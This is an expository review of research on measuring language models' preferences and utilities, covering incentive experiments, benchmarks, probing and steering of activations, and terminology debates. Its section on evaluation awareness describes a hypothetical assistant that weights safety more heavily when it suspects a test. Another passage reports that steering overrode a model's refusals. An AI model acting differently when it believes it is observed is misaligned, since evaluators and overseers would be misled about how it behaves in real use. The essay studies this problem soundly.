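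The tests with tools are closest to the work companies now give to AI agents. The models, which could run commands and programs and search the web, attempted 53 research problems and 16 hacking problems, five times for each of their five most and five least preferred recipients. If half of the attempts succeeded and all were independent, the success rates for the two groups of recipients would have to differ by about 4 percentage points on the research problems, or 7 on the hacking problems, for the difference to be significant. The tests would therefore almost certainly miss an effect as small as the one in the reading test.

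Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted Thurstone's model to choices that seven language models made between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told each language model that it was in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models compared the texts without knowing which outcome the writer had been promised.

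| First version of the prompt | Second version | Share of decided comparisons won by the first (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome that the model ranks high | Promises an outcome that it ranks low | 51.2% (48.7% to 53.6%) |
| Urges the model to make a strong effort | Doesn't | 76.8% (71.8% to 81.8%) |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1% to 65.7%) |
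| Promises a harmful outcome | Mentions no outcome | 40.5% (35.7% to 45.3%) |

Replacing a promised outcome that a model ranked low with one it ranked high made almost no difference, even though the models could write better when urged to and the judges could detect the improvement. The models weren't simply ignoring the promised outcome, because it did matter when it was harmful.

This is good evidence that the utilities don't act as incentives for better writing, at least in these tasks, but it doesn't show that the models have no preferences. A person may prefer one charity to another and still write an equally good essay for either, because she takes pride in her work or doubts that the sponsor will pay. Researchers have to measure a system's effort directly to predict how hard it will work.

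The weights can also change when a choice involves someone else's decisions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares weights from standard one-off decisions with weights from strategic games. The models put less weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment in the games, and the weight on the environment fell substantially in every model. This change need not come from preferences alone, because a player's move also depends on what she expects the other player to do, as in the ultimatum game.

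### Values or surface features

A person's choices can follow a value, such as avoiding harm, or a surface feature that happens to accompany it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models rely on the value or the surface feature when they predict a user's choices. Suppose a user always prefers an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The model sees 5 to 40 such choices and then predicts whether the user would prefer an agent that avoids harm but writes informally, or one that is fair but writes formally.

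The model gives weight v to the user's value and weight s to the surface feature. In the examples, the preferred option always has both, so they provide information only about v + s. In the test, the log-odds of following the value are v − s. The nine models followed the value in 30% of cases on average, which corresponds to a v − s of about −0.85, and all nine were below 50%. Telling them to follow the deeper value raised the average to 33%, and asking them to reason first lowered it to 25%.

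Showing 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because every example combines the value and the feature in the same way, like the commuting records in which the car always cost 15 cents for each minute saved. The examples don't determine which prediction is correct, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting from the value isn't always reasonable. In one of their validation studies, people predicted the choice that matched the value 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user held. The 30% is therefore better evidence of what models assume when the data are ambiguous than of a failure to understand values.

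The benchmark measures how models interpret other people's choices, but its design would also help test claims about a model's own values. For example, to separate beneficence from a preference for intensive treatment, researchers could add medical cases where the less intensive treatment is better for the patient and see which option the model recommends.

### When the system recognises the test

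Anyone who uses an experiment to predict what a system will do elsewhere assumes that its systematic utility is the same in both places. This assumption fails if the system recognises the test and answers differently because of it. Slama and colleagues list this possibility, known as evaluation awareness, as a limitation of their study and say its effect on their results is unclear.

Suppose an assistant chooses insurance for customers, and its systematic utility is

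V = (0.2 + 0.6t) × safety − 0.1 × dollars

where t is 1 when it thinks it is being tested and 0 otherwise. If it recognises every menu in an experiment as a test, the analyst will estimate a weight of 0.8 on safety and conclude that it would pay $8 for each extra point. With real customers it would pay only $2. Its test choices can fit the logit formula perfectly and stay the same when the wording changes, so the weights are a correct summary of those choices. Adding more test menus won't expose the problem, because t is 1 on all of them.

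The researcher therefore needs t to vary. One approach is to make the choice part of ordinary work, as Khan and colleagues did with their cover letters. It also helps to hide the comparison. Zhou and Ackerman mentioned only one outcome in each prompt, so a model that suspected a test still couldn't tell which outcomes they were comparing.

Researchers could also estimate t. Slama and colleagues cite work on detecting evaluation awareness in a model's internal state and on increasing or reducing it. An analyst could include such a measurement in the utility function and check whether the weight on safety changes with it. If the weight stays the same, that is some evidence against the problem, but the evidence is only as reliable as the measurement. If a system could distinguish every test from real use without leaving a detectable trace, only records of real use would reveal the difference,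 and those would have the usual defects of revealed-preference data.

### Reading and altering internal utilities

Behaviour alone can't show that a system computes anything like a utility. Researchers can look for one in the activations, the lists of numbers that a language model calculates at each layer as it processes a text. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did this with two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They repeatedly offered each model two tasks, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and let it choose which to do. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task. They then trained a linear probe, a formula that predicts the utility from the activations h:

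predicted utility = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. On new tasks, the predictions had a correlation with the fitted utilities of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. They remained accurate for topics left out of the training data.

A probe could succeed just by recognising the kind of task, since a model that prefers maths will give most maths problems a high utility. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained another probe on the output of a separate program that encodes the content of a text, and it was less accurate. They also told Gemma to play an evil character. The original probe had rated harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones, but now rated them 1.15 points above. The content probe still rated harmful tasks lower. The activations therefore carry information about how the model currently ranks the tasks, as well as what the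 tasks are about.

A model may hold this information without using it to choose. To test whether Gemma uses it, the researchers added a multiple of w to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. When this change was 6% of the activations' average size, Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when the signs were reversed. Changes of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

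In Gemma, a direction that predicts the fitted utilities can also control the choice between tasks. In Qwen, the probe predicted utilities even better, but steering along its direction produced no comparable change in choices. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's different architecture may be the reason. The failed steering doesn't rule out an internal utility in Qwen, but it shows that a probe's accuracy isn't enough to establish one.

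*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why the two tests can give different results. A probe reads the activations, whereas steering changes them, so its effect depends on how the rest of the model responds. The paper compares models from three families and finds that probes keep most of their accuracy when transferred from one model to another, while steering directions lose more of their effect in most pairs of models. The directions used to read a concept may therefore be more similar across models than those used to change it.

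Even in Gemma, it is unclear what the direction represents. Steering along it also overrode the model's refusals of harmful requests, so it may represent willingness to do a task rather than a judgement that the task is good. Gilg and colleagues also found other directions that predict preferences, and they don't claim that theirs is the only one.

The results also complicate the idea that the values belong to the model. When Gemma played an evil character, its preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with its usual ones. The probe trained on the usual preferences still predicted the evil character's with a correlation of 0.24, and steering along the probe's direction changed the choices of every character the researchers tried. The characters thus seem to share some internal machinery despite having different preferences. This sharing may have limits, because a probe for Qwen's usual preferences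 did not help predict those of a version further trained to be sadistic.

### Whether "belief" and "utility" are the right words

Researchers who present such results often face objections to their vocabulary. In Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a satirical dialogue on Andrew Gelman's blog, a speaker wants to infer utilities from language models' reported beliefs and medical decisions. The audience objects to the word "beliefs", arguing that "Models are just patterns of activation." The speaker offers "subjective distributions", "risk representations" and finally "states" instead, but the audience rejects each one, and time runs out before the speaker can present the results.

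The speaker argues in defence that human beliefs are hard to observe too. What people say they believe depends on how the researcher asks, often breaks the rules of probability, and doesn't always explain what they do. A reader of the blog likened the study to Rust's work on bus engines, which inferred Harold Zurcher's costs from his decisions without asking him. Another reader, Dale, objected that "belief" implies consciousness and encourages people to treat a machine as a person. Hullman replied that she didn't want to dismiss this concern and was sceptical of claims that language models have human-like feelings. But "belief" is also the standard technical name for a decision-maker's probabilities, so she thought the speaker faced a dilemma.

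Bryan Wilder, a co-author of the diagnostic study by Yamin and colleagues, defends the technical sense in *do llms have beliefs*. He relies on a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which shows that an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences must act as if it were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. We can call those probabilities the agent's beliefs.

Savage's approach infers probabilities from bets. Suppose a doctor can choose between a bet that pays $100 if her patient has a disease and one that pays $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. If she is indifferent between them, she acts as if the probability of disease were 30%. Both bets have the same prize, so how she weighs missed cases against false alarms doesn't affect the answer, though it does when an analyst sees only whom she treats. The method requires that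 $100 be worth the same to her whether or not the patient is ill.

This definition is harder to apply to a language model. The prize is imaginary, and Zhou and Ackerman's results give some reason to doubt that a promised outcome motivates a model. The theorem also requires coherent preferences, which researchers can test for. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' reported probabilities and diagnoses with those of an ideal decision-maker. If a model's choices change with the layout of the menu or the presence of a worse option, no single set of beliefs and utilities fits them all, and the definition applies only approximately.

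The comparison with people supports using "belief" and "utility" for patterns in a model's choices, but it doesn't establish that a model has experiences. Defining the terms precisely doesn't fully answer Dale's concern, because most people who read that an AI system "believes" or "values" something won't know the definitions. One commenter on Hullman's post suggested that authors should say at the start that they borrowed the terms from research on people and that language models don't have beliefs in the same sense.
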